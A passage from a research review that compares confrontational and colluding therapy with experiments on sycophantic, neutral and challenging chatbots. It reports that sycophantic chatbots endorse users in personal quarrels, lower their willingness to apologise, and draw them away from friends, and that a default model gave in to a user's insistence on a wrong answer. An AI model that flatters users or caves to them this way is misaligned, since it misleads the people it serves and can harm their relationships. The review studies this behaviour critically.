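| Hospital programme that confronted older alcoholic patients with their failures | Programme with empathic staff | Less than half the abstinence rate after a year |
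| Talks by victims of drunk driving | Usual penalties only | No effect on first offenders; more reoffending by repeat offenders |

This is stronger evidence of harm than anything on collusion. But many of the other trials in the review found no difference, which shows only that attack didn't help. The results for people with low self-esteem and for repeat offenders come from subgroups, where chance findings are common. The hospital programmes differed in other ways besides how much they confronted people. Miller, who developed a rival method, also had a stake in the conclusion. Even so, if attack had large benefits, at least a few of these trials should have found them.

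Confrontation can also fail because relatives decide not to go through with it. Vernon Johnson, a clergyman, devised the family "intervention", in which relatives surprise a drinker with a prepared account of the damage. In a trial with 130 relatives and friends of drinkers, counsellors prepared one group for such a meeting, and 70% of that group decided not to hold it. Johnson's approach brought 21% of the drinkers into treatment, compared with 64% when relatives learned a behavioural approach.

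In a more recent trial with the opposite result, Romanian doctors filmed patients during delirium tremens, a dangerous confusion caused by alcohol withdrawal, and later showed them the film while explaining the symptoms. Fewer of these patients relapsed than in the comparison group. The doctor who gave the treatment also collected the results and knew who had received it, so the finding needs repeating. The film is harsh evidence however it is presented, but White and Miller suggest that a calm explanation may have a very different effect from the earlier method, in which therapists provoked patients on film and then argued with them about it. This suggestion fits their broader proposal that confrontation should be a goal, helping people to face their situation, which a counsellor can pursue gently.

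### Casualties in encounter groups

Participants were also attacked in some encounter groups, which were popular in the 1960s and 1970s among people who wanted personal growth and did not regard themselves as patients. In the best-known study of these groups, Lieberman, Yalom and Miles (1973) randomly assigned 210 Stanford students to 18 groups, most of which had an experienced leader. The groups met for 30 hours. Another 69 students did not attend a group. Yalom (1995), in *The Theory and Practice of Group Psychotherapy*, reports that about a third of those who started had changed for the better six months afterwards. Sixteen (8%) were "casualties", people who had suffered lasting psychological harm that the researchers attributed to the group.

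The researchers could infer little about how leaders behaved from the schools they belonged to, so they sorted leaders by what observers saw them do. Smith's *What Is the Effect of Being in an Encounter Group?* compares two of these types. "Energisers" were dominating and demanding but also warm. "Providers" were caring, less forceful, and attentive to each member.

| | Energisers | Providers |
|---|---|---|
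| Casualties | 17% | 3% |
| Dropped out | 17% | 8% |
| Members' self-esteem | Fell | Rose |
| Members' liking for others | Fell | Rose |

One energiser whose group had three casualties called its members "too infantile to take responsibility for themselves", and said he had gone ahead and enjoyed himself. The leader had attacked some casualties, or had failed to protect them from attacks by other members. Other casualties could not show the emotion the group demanded.

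Smith objects that the researchers defined casualties more broadly for group members than for other students. They counted students outside the groups only if they entered therapy, and 3% did. For group members, they also conducted interviews and counted some people who had never sought help. If only those who entered therapy are counted, seven of the 209 group members in Smith's count were casualties, which is also 3%. The study therefore can't show that encounter groups as a whole were riskier than ordinary student life.

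This objection applies less to the comparison between leaders, because the researchers looked for casualties in the same way in every group and students did not choose their leader. But there were only five energisers and three providers, and with about a dozen students in each group, the providers' 3% was probably one person.

Smith also concludes that no severe casualties occurred where leaders showed warmth, but he describes the energisers as warm, and some of the severe casualties came from their groups. Of the five energisers, only the two from Synanon scored low on caring. His conclusion could hold if all of those casualties came from these two leaders' groups. If any came from the other three leaders' groups, his findings would suggest that a warm manner does not make relentless pressure safe.

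Yalom reports that group members did better the more their leader cared for them and the more the leader explained what was happening. A moderate amount of challenging and confronting was associated with the best results. Too little left a group lifeless, and too much stirred up more than its members could absorb.

### How quickly the harm shows

The harm from attacking clients is likely to show early, because they argue or leave, while collusion is likely to look like success, because they are content. The addiction trials partly support the first expectation. Clients resisted confrontational counsellors within the session, and in two trials many more of them dropped out.

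The encounter groups are a serious exception. Students led by energisers were the most enthusiastic when their groups ended, but a third of them had changed their minds six months later. Some people who had suffered intense harm still recommended encounter groups to others. The leaders recognised only two of the sixteen casualties. People who dropped out were no more likely than others to be casualties, and Smith thinks they protected themselves by leaving. If so, a low dropout rate could mean that the people at risk had stayed.

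The students who were harmed had also begun with entirely positive views of encounter groups, while those who gained most had been cautious. A user who is eager for an AI assistant to treat them harshly may not be able to tolerate it.

The best support for the idea that collusion looks like success comes from reassurance, which brings immediate relief before the doubt returns. Couples in which one partner has OCD show part of this pattern. More accommodation is associated with greater relationship satisfaction when symptoms are mild, but with less when they are severe. The harm is often clear to relatives, though, because their own quality of life suffers.

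For therapists, the idea rests mostly on clinical opinion. *Mostly harmless?*, a paper on the adverse effects of psychotherapy, cites clinical experience for its claim that these effects are more likely when a patient becomes too dependent on the therapist and stops solving problems alone. Simpson and Navot's client Serena is only a partial example, because reassurance made her more dependent but never satisfied her. The validation group in the trial by Linehan and colleagues looks more like success that hides a problem, because nobody dropped out but drug use gradually rose again, although validation is not collusion.

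No study has followed clients whose therapists colluded with them and compared their satisfaction at the time against their later outcomes. The Stanford researchers found most of their casualties by asking group members to name others who had been hurt, and they went back to the students months later to see whether the harm had lasted. Researchers looking for harm from collusion would need to use similar methods, and in programmes for violent men that would mean asking the men's partners.

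## What happens when clients choose support or challenge

Preference matching means giving clients the kind of therapy or therapist behaviour they say they want. A client who asks a therapist to challenge them is doing much the same as a user who sets an assistant to be blunt, so if preference matching made therapy work better, that would be a good argument for letting users choose. It does seem to help a little when clients choose between whole treatments, such as psychotherapy and medication, but there is no good evidence yet that it helps when they choose between support and challenge.

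### The Cooper-Norcross inventory

The psychologists Mick Cooper and John Norcross developed the Cooper-Norcross Inventory of Preferences, a questionnaire for therapists to use with new clients. Each of its 18 items puts opposite preferences at the two ends of a line, such as focusing on specific goals and not focusing on them, and the client marks a point between them. The items form four scales, which cover how much the therapist directs the sessions, how emotionally intense they are, whether they concentrate on the past or the present, and whether the therapist offers "warm support" or "focused challenge". The support-challenge scale has five items and runs from 15 (all support) to −15 (all challenge). A score of four or more in either direction counts as a strong preference.

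Like the slider from "collaborative" to "combative", this scale treats warmth and challenge as opposites, although a therapist can be warm and challenging at once. It also mixes tone and stance. One item is about support or confrontation, which many people probably read as a question about manner. Another is about whether the therapist should challenge the client's beliefs and views. A third contrasts challenging the client's behaviour with supporting it unconditionally, which is close to asking whether the client wants agreement.

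People's answers suggest that they notice the difference. *Differences in psychotherapy preferences between psychotherapy trainees and laypeople* (Heinze et al., 2022) reports that the items on challenging beliefs and behaviour seemed to differ from the other three, both statistically and in content. In *Psychotherapy Preferences of Laypersons and Mental Health Professionals* (Cooper, Norcross et al., 2019), 1,305 members of the British and American public had an average total of −0.13, almost exactly neutral. But on the item about support or confrontation, they preferred support by 1.7 points out of a possible 3, so their answers to the other four items must have averaged about half a point towards challenge. Perhaps many of them wanted a therapist who would question them without being confrontational, a preference the total doesn't show.

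The scale is also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha is higher when people who score high on one item of a scale also score high on the others, and researchers usually want it to be at least .70. For support and challenge, it was between .55 and .63 in four groups of British and American respondents. Among clients at one clinic, where alpha was .63 and scores had a standard deviation of 4.8, the typical error in one person's score was about 4.8 × √(1 − .63), or 2.9 points. A client with no real preference could therefore score close to the cutoff for a "strong" preference by chance.

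### What people say they want

| Who answered | Number | Average score | Strongly prefer support | Strongly prefer challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American public | 1,305 | −0.1 | 23% | 25% |
| Laypeople recruited online and at universities | 228 | −0.3 | 19% | 23% |
| Mental health professionals, mostly British | 615 | 0.4 | 26% | 21% |
| Clients about to start therapy, UK | 458 | −1.8 | 9% | 33% |
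| German laypeople | 969 | −1.4 | – | – |
| German trainee therapists | 466 | −3.1 | – | – |

The professionals in the 2019 survey answered as if they were the client. They wanted much less direction from a therapist than the public did, and more emotional intensity, but the two groups did not differ meaningfully on support and challenge. Therapists who go by their own preferences might therefore misjudge how much direction clients want, but on average they would not be far wrong about challenge.

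The German trainees wanted more challenge than laypeople (*d* = 0.35). But Heinze and colleagues asked the trainees about therapy for their patients and the laypeople about therapy for themselves. People may recommend more challenge for others than they would choose for themselves. Heinze and colleagues cite an earlier study in which psychiatrists recommended medication more often for patients with an anxiety disorder than for psychiatrists with the same disorder. The people who design an assistant's default manner could make a similar mistake by choosing more challenge for users than they would want themselves.

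Clients about to start therapy were more than three times as likely to want strong challenge as strong support. They had referred themselves to a low-cost clinic that did not accept people whose main problem was a psychotic disorder, a personality disorder or addiction. They filled in a questionnaire before their first appointment, so they were predicting what they would like. Experiments in which people try several chatbots before picking one come closer to a real choice.

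Women wanted more support than men in both of the 2019 samples and at the clinic, but the difference was modest. In the public sample, the averages were 0.9 and −1.2, both well short of a strong preference. Asking users would be a much better way to learn what they prefer than going by their sex.

Many clients want both support and challenge. *Clients' Preferences for Their Therapists' Relational Styles in Psychotherapy* (Di Malta, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 13 people who had finished up to 24 sessions. Ten wanted the therapist to be active and provide input, challenge and guidance, and eight wanted warmth and validation. At least five must therefore have wanted both, but on the inventory they would have had to trade one for the other.

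### The case for matching

*The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018) provides the main evidence for matching, pooling 53 studies with over 16,000 clients. Clients who got what they preferred had better outcomes than those who did not, though the effect was small (*d* = 0.28). The average matched client did better than about 61% of unmatched clients, where 50% would mean no benefit. A later version of the analysis covers 51 studies and has the same main results.

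The effect on dropout was larger. Clients who did not get their preference had 1.79 times the odds of dropping out. For example, if 20% of clients who got their preference dropped out, about 31% of the others would.

Swift and colleagues found that the type of preference made no significant difference, but their analysis included so few studies of therapist style that it could easily have missed one. Most of the studies were about choices between treatments. Even the research on "activity preferences", the category that includes style, has mostly compared formats such as group and individual therapy. The result is therefore weak evidence that matching a therapist's style works as well as matching the treatment.

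Clients might also benefit for reasons other than the match between treatment and preference. Someone who chooses a treatment may feel more committed to it, and someone whose therapist asks about their wishes may feel respected, whatever happens next. Part of the effect could also be harm to the comparison group from having a request refused, since a person who wanted to talk to someone and was given pills has a reason to be disappointed and leave. An assistant that won't be blunt when asked might likewise lose users without being any less helpful to those who stay.

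### Matching the therapist's style

Cooper, van Rijn and colleagues (2021), in *Activity Preferences in Psychotherapy*, tested the match on style at the UK clinic described above. They followed 470 clients of 179 trainee therapists, whose approaches were person-centred, Gestalt, humanistic, integrative and transactional analysis. Staff assigned clients to therapists mainly by availability and did not use the inventory.

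To measure how well each client's therapy fitted, the researchers asked supervisors how suitable each approach was for clients with a strong preference for warm support, for direction and so on. On a scale from 1 to 5, person-centred therapy scored 4.1 for clients who wanted warm support. Transactional analysis, which teaches therapists to challenge outdated beliefs, scored 3.0. The researchers standardised these ratings and the clients' preferences, so that both were in standard deviations from their averages, and added up the gaps across the inventory's four scales:

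misfit = Σ |client's preference − rating of the approach|

If matching helps, clients with less misfit should improve more, but they did not improve more on any of six measures of distress and functioning. They also did not report a stronger therapeutic alliance at the tenth session. In one follow-up analysis with a shortened inventory, clients with more misfit had the stronger alliance, but this was one result among many and may be due to chance.

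The test included 470 clients, but it had several weaknesses. It used the name of the therapy as a stand-in for what the therapist did. All five approaches were humanistic or relational, so even the worst-matched clients probably had fairly warm therapists. Trainees could also see their clients' answers and may have adjusted their style enough to remove much of the mismatch. The researchers had no data on dropout, which matching seems to affect most.

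The misfit score also combines four preferences, so the other three could hide a poor fit on support and challenge. A separate analysis of clients with strong preferences also found no benefit from matching, but only 43 clients strongly preferred support. If they were spread evenly across the therapies, about 12 of them had person-centred therapy, which is too few to detect anything but a very large benefit. The study provides no evidence that matching on support and challenge helps, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

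### Why did clients who wanted challenge improve more?

Cooper and colleagues found that clients who preferred challenge improved more than those who preferred support on four of the six measures. They illustrate this with two clients who both start at 13 on a 27-point depression questionnaire. One scores 10 on the inventory, a very strong preference for support, and the other scores −10, a very strong preference for challenge. Their model predicts that by session 20 the client who wanted support will have improved by 4.3 points and the one who wanted challenge by 7.9.

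The gap of 3.6 points is easy to reconstruct. The model assumes that clients improve quickly at first and then more slowly, in proportion to the natural logarithm of the session number. Each extra point towards support reduces that improvement by 0.06. The clients are 20 points apart, so the predicted gap is:

0.06 × 20 × ln(20) ≈ 3.6

The published standard error for the 0.06 is 0.02, so the gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 points. The example is also extreme, since few clients score as high as 10 and the average client had about 16 sessions. The same calculation gives a gap of only 1.4 points for two clients who just reach the cut-offs for a strong preference, at 4 and −4.

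Even a large gap would not show that challenge made anyone better, because the inventory recorded what clients wanted before they met a therapist, and nobody measured how much challenge they received. Two depressed clients might see the same trainee and get the same treatment. One asks for challenge because she has already decided to leave a job that makes her miserable and wants help doing it. The other asks for support because he isn't sure he wants to change anything. She would probably improve more, so a preference for challenge would predict improvement even though both clients were treated the same way.

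Cooper and colleagues suggest that clients who ask for challenge may be more motivated, while some who ask for support may be hoping for sympathy or may depend more on the therapist. They also suggest that clients who ask for challenge may have more specific problems, which are easier to solve and to measure. Someone who is vaguely unhappy may first need to work out what is wrong, which could take months without lowering a depression score. Support might be the better treatment for such clients, even though they improve more slowly.

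If challenge itself had helped the clients who asked for it, they should have gained most in the more challenging therapies. The researchers found no sign of this, and overall outcomes did not differ significantly between kinds of therapy. These comparisons have all the weaknesses of the test of matching, but they give no reason to prefer the explanation that challenge itself helped.

A company could easily misread its own data in the same way. If users who chose a blunt assistant finished more of their projects than those who chose a warm one, the bluntness may have helped, or people determined to finish may have been more likely to choose it. To tell which, the company would have to assign users a blunt or warm assistant at random, ideally after asking which they wanted.

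### Matching within a course of therapy

Jacobsen, Falkenström and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the matching effect*, looked instead at changes within each client's therapy, as Rubel and colleagues did with ruptures. They followed 366 adults treated by 50 therapists in Denmark. Before starting, clients rated how much they wanted each of 25 activities, such as talking through feelings or getting concrete advice. At sessions 4, 7 and 10, they rated how much of each they had received. They also rated the alliance and their symptoms during therapy.

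Clients generally wanted more of these activities than they got. When a therapist moved closer to what a client had asked for, the client tended to rate the alliance higher. This held for every type of activity and across most sessions. The effects on symptoms were inconsistent. According to Simply Psychology's summary, *Session-by-session preference matching strengthens the therapeutic alliance*, more practical support later in therapy predicted fewer symptoms, while too much emotional expression early on predicted slightly more symptoms. The researchers did not find that better matching reduced symptoms by strengthening the alliance.

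The study tracked preferences less closely than the title of that summary suggests, because clients stated them only once. Their wishes may have changed by the tenth session, and Heinze and colleagues cite older research in which clients' preferences for approval and advice did change with the phase of treatment. Since most clients wanted more of everything, therapists who moved closer to their wishes were usually doing more. Clients may have come to like a more active therapist, whether or not the therapist was doing what they had asked for. The questionnaire covered support, advice and emotional expression but had no scale for challenge, so the study provides little evidence about clients who want their beliefs questioned.

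Still, the alliance result is the best evidence that following clients' wishes during therapy has an effect. A good alliance makes it easier for a therapist to challenge a client later, so preferences are worth taking seriously even if symptoms don't improve directly. The result is also a reason to be cautious about judging an agreeableness setting by user ratings, because users might feel closer to an assistant that follows their instructions without being better off.

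Therapists who ask about clients' preferences don't have to follow them. Heinze and colleagues describe four options recommended by Norcross and Cooper: do what the client wants, adapt it to the circumstances, propose an alternative, or refer the client to someone else. They warn that complying could amount to malpractice if a patient with a phobia wanted to avoid exposure therapy. Most software settings offer only the first option. An assistant could also propose an alternative. If the birthday user had asked it always to take their side, it could say that it will be kind about the hurt but can't tell them that the sister doesn't care.

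### Clients who resist direction

A therapist can also adapt their approach to a client's personality, whatever the client asks for. One relevant trait is reactance, the tendency to push back when told what to do, which worried the early researchers on delusions. In a 2026 article for the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), Mick Cooper reviews the research and reports that reactant clients tend to do better in less directive therapies and more compliant clients in more directive ones.

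This would be an exception to a mild general tendency in favour of direction. Cooper describes a trial with more than 500 participants that compared cognitive behavioural therapy with person-centred therapy, which is much less directive. The two groups were doing equally well at six months, but the cognitive behavioural group was doing somewhat better on depression at twelve months. An average can hide clients who would have done better with the other therapy, and reactance may be one way to identify them.

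Cooper's conclusion about direction is a reason to give reactant clients more control. It leaves open how much to challenge them, so it does not show that they need more agreement. The inventory has separate scales for directing and challenging. A therapist can set homework and teach breathing exercises without disputing anything the client believes, or question a belief closely while leaving every decision to the client.

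For a reactant user, an assistant could keep the warm challenge in the birthday case but drop the closing instruction, "I'd ask her first." It could say, "I don't think one missed birthday shows that she doesn't care, but it's your decision." This disputes the belief just as clearly and gives the user less to resist.

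## Experiments with agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots

No trial of therapy has included a therapist who simply takes the client's side, but researchers can easily build a chatbot that does. They can instruct one chatbot to agree with people and another to question them, then randomly assign people to one or the other. But the participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary adults recruited online, and most talked to the chatbot only once.

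### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two of the experiments used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, but the AI model GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants imagined being the person asking and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising.

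In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other disapproved. The table shows how people who got endorsement differed from those who got disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Felt in the right | Willing to repair |
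|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, with tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Scenarios, with supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants were also more likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person after a disapproving reply (75%) than after an endorsing one (50%).

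The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Someone who took part in a quarrel knows far more about it than the chatbot does, whereas someone reading a scenario has only a few paragraphs to go on. Even so, a single short chat made a one-point difference in how people judged their own conduct.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who states an opinion, asks what to do, and gets suggestions that never question the opinion. Without a neutral condition or a group that had no conversation, the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from endorsement and how much came from disapproval.

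It is also unclear who should have apologised in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, because nobody had judged them as Reddit readers had judged the scenarios. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise did not help them. The live chats do show that people take a chatbot's judgement seriously when it is based on only one side of the story. In the birthday case, that is a reason to worry about both the agreeing reply and an overconfident challenge.

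One of the scenario experiments varied tone and stance separately. Replies were either warm and human-like or flat and machine-like, and each kind came in an endorsing and a disapproving version. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a flat "Yes. Cut her off" would probably sway the birthday user about as much as the affectionate version.

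Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to prevent the harm. By the same reasoning, a user who picks a warmer tone probably runs little extra risk, as long as the assistant's stance stays the same. They did not test a hostile tone, so their result doesn't apply to users who ask the assistant to be brutal.

In the other scenario experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought a person wrote it, but endorsement swayed them just as much when they thought it came from an AI. This modestly supports applying findings about human advisers to AI, at least when the adviser is a stranger who writes a few paragraphs. That support doesn't extend to findings about therapists whom clients have known for months.

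Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back for advice. They often described the endorsing chatbots as objective, fair or honest. Nobody had told them that the chatbot would take their side. Someone who had chosen an agreeable setting could discount the chatbot's praise, but none of the three experiments tested whether people do.

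### Three weeks of advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports five experiments with 3,075 American participants in total. One was a three-week trial, included because people who confide in an assistant tend to do it repeatedly.

Researchers first asked 228 people what they would want when seeking advice from an AI system or from someone close to them. People wanted much more understanding (*d* = 0.77) and more recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64) from the person than from the AI system, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher on understanding (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), the kinds of support the first group had mainly wanted from other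 people, but no higher on practical advice.

In the third experiment, 592 people had a similar conversation and then thought about discussing the same situation with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18). They also felt slightly more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (*d* = 0.26). The researchers did not check how the real conversations went.

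In the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement might do harm. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral group.

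| Measure | Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | Size of *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for advice from close people over the chatbot | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) | 0.20 |
| How much better people understood them than the chatbot did | Smaller gap (0.13 points against 0.56) | 0.25 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | 0.03 |
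| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference | 0.06 |

The statistically significant effects are small. A typical member of the neutral group scored higher on satisfaction than about 58% of the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably argue that small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users, but the same would be true of small benefits.

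The finding about satisfaction, which gives the paper part of its title, has another weakness. The people without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, but the question about satisfaction was in the weekly ones. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot made people less satisfied with their friends or the neutral one made them more satisfied.

Participants liked the challenging chatbot least in several respects. Compared with people who used it, those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They were also more certain of their views, but no more certain than people who used the neutral chatbot, which suggests that challenge lowered people's certainty more than agreement raised it.

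Being challenged in a dozen conversations did not make people detectably unhappier. General well-being did not differ between people who used the sycophantic chatbot and those who used either of the others, so the lift people got from each agreeable conversation apparently did not last. Dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots either. That result is more favorable to challenge than the addiction trials in which clients walked out, but the researchers paid participants a $10 bonus for completing all 12 conversations. Ordinary users have no such incentive to return to an assistant that keeps disputing their plans.

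The sycophantic chatbot had no effect on humility, which is evidence against both hopes and fears about sycophancy. People tend to become readier to admit they might be wrong when others make them feel understood, but the chatbot did not produce this benefit. It also did not inflate people's opinions of themselves. However, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to think themselves better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. Those conversations were about politics, which may explain the difference, or the effect may fade or be unreliable.

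Ibrahim and colleagues ran another experiment, with 1,099 people, whose results don't fit easily with those of Cheng and colleagues. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had used the neutral one, and were just as willing to take the other person's perspective. Blaming someone isn't quite the same as feeling in the right. But if endorsement does little compared with a neutral chatbot, perhaps much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving replies.

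All the chatbots in the trial ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the assistants people use now. A newer model might be more persuasive in any of the three roles.

### Validation and agreement in one instruction

Ibrahim and colleagues gave the sycophantic chatbot a single set of instructions to agree with the user and support their views. The neutral chatbot took two steps because language models tend to be sycophantic by default. The model first wrote an answer without any instruction about its stance, and the researchers then used a second request to have a model remove any validating or affirming language. For the challenging chatbot, they used the neutral instructions and added a hidden exchange in which a user appeared to ask for flaws and contradictions.

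This makes the neutral chatbot impartial, but it also takes away the kindness. For the birthday message, the three chatbots would differ roughly as follows.

| Chatbot | The user's hurt | The user's plan | Nearest birthday reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Validates it | Endorses it | The agreeing reply |
| Neutral | Leaves it unvalidated | Takes no side | None |
| Challenging | Has no instruction to validate it | Disputes it | The warm challenge without "I'm sorry, that must have stung" |

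None of the chatbots in the experiment gave the validating reply or the full warm challenge, which are closest to what therapists learn to do. Despite the identical instructions on tone, an answer with no validation is bound to sound cooler. So when people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot, they could have been responding to "it makes sense that you're hurt" or to "you're right to cut her off", and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

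If agreement draws people away from their friends, a company could prevent this with a fixed limit on agreeing without grounds. But if feeling understood is enough to draw them away, the limit would not help, because a kind assistant that never endorsed a bad plan would have the same effect.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' analysis, feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift towards seeking advice from the chatbot, while greater certainty did not explain it. But the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to feel understood, so this result has the same weakness as the correlations from therapy sessions. They also suspect that an assistant that remembers everything about a user might produce similar effects without being sycophantic.

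Instructing a chatbot to be sycophantic generally changes several traits at once. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people rated the chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic as far more uncritical than the others (*d* = 2.17), but also far more obsequious (*d* = 1.85) and somewhat more excited (*d* = 0.46). If people were swayed by such a chatbot, or liked it, a researcher would not know which of these traits was responsible.

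Rathje and colleagues came closer to separating the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. Sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. They found that the one-sided presentation of facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

On that account, the most harmful part of the agreeing reply is "Someone who cared about you would have been there", because it gives the user a one-sided reason to believe the worst. Telling the user that their hurt makes sense would mostly make the conversation more pleasant. This fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that tone did not change people's judgements. If the account also holds for personal quarrels, an assistant could validate freely as long as it was strict about evidence. But a quarrel with a sister involves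 mostly feelings and guesses, with fewer facts to select from than in politics, so validation might be more persuasive there.

### Liking the chatbot and thinking harder

Hall and Hart (2026) asked in their paper's title whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether the human preference for validation makes it do so. Lee (2026) describes their experiment in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 people chose a romantic or relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model in its default state.

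People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer answers and developed their thoughts more fully, which Hall and Hart took as a sign of greater mental effort. The default model was much like the validating one in all these respects. Lee gives the direction of these results but not their size.

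Longer answers are hard to interpret, though. A person who writes three paragraphs to a chatbot that has just questioned them may be thinking hard, or may be defending themselves, as the drinkers did with confrontational counsellors. People can also feel they have learned something when they have not. Lee points out that the experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and that each person had only one conversation.

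*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Naveed and Fain, measured both how much people revised their writing and how much it improved. The 198 participants wrote two short emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from a chatbot. People with an "objective" chatbot, instructed to judge claims on their merits, added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about 9 for people with the default model. But their emails did not improve significantly more than the default group's (0.34 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.29).

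Another 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They gave the objective chatbot the following average ratings out of 5:

| Rating | Objective chatbot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 3.66 | 4.47 (strongly sycophantic chatbot) |
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 (default model) |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 (default model) |

Naveed and Fain told the objective chatbot to stay respectful and avoid needless harshness, but people still found it less respectful than the other chatbots. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it, because the instructions changed both.

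People's confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective chatbot, compared with 4% with the default model. But with every chatbot, people changed their opinion in a little over a third of discussions. With about 50 people per chatbot, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

People rated the default model much like the sycophantic ones, as in Hall and Hart's experiment. Naveed and Fain used a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, so this result is probably not specific to one product. The ratings may be similar because the default also sometimes gives in to users. In tests where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the objective chatbot ended up correct 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. People who never change an agreeableness setting may therefore already have a fairly agreeable assistant, and making it more agreeable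 may not please them more.

A chatbot that challenges people can also lose their trust. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepared for a discussion with others by talking to a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or gave both sides. They described the reinforcing and balanced chatbots as friendly, responsive and knowledgeable, and criticised the opposing one as rigid and inconsistent. Some of this criticism was probably deserved, because a chatbot instructed to oppose has to find fault with good arguments as well as bad ones. The more favourable descriptions of the balanced chatbot suggest that people can accept hearing the other side when the chatbot doesn't seem biased against them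 from the start.

### Disputing a belief with evidence

A chatbot can change people's minds even if they don't like it. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model that argued against it, using evidence relevant to each person's reasons. According to *Just the Facts* (2026), a substantial fraction of believers revised their views, and the effects were unusually large (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15). Costello and colleagues reported that the reduction in belief lasted for at least two months.

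For comparison, Freeman and colleagues' therapy for persecutory delusions had an effect of 0.86. These figures aren't really equivalent, because closely grouped starting scores inflated the 0.86, and people who doubt the official account of an assassination are not usually ill. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that people with firm beliefs always hold on to them when contradicted.

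*Just the Facts* tested why these conversations work by changing the AI's instructions in several ways. Only telling the AI to persuade people without factual evidence and arguments substantially weakened the effect. The study also analysed what the AI wrote and what participants said about it. Beliefs fell further where the AI relied on factual argument, and the larger falls were not linked to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. These text findings are only correlations, but the changes to the instructions were experimental, so the case that evidence matters is fairly strong. The AI's manner may still matter too, because an AI that insulted people might not have kept them reading long enough to reach the evidence.

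This seems to contradict the claim from motivational interviewing that arguing makes people argue back. One difference is that the therapists who argued with delusions in the 1978 trial offered little beyond denial. A language model can answer the particular document or coincidence that a believer finds convincing, then answer the next one the believer raises. *Just the Facts* suggests that people might be as effective if they could supply comparable evidence.

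Drinking differs from belief in a conspiracy theory because a drinker usually knows the relevant facts already. The birthday case differs because the assistant can't look up why the sister missed the day, as it can look up what happened to an airliner. It could point out how little the user knows and suggest asking her, but it would have no counterevidence to present. The results on conspiracy theories therefore support a firm stance on matters of public record much more strongly than on other people's motives.

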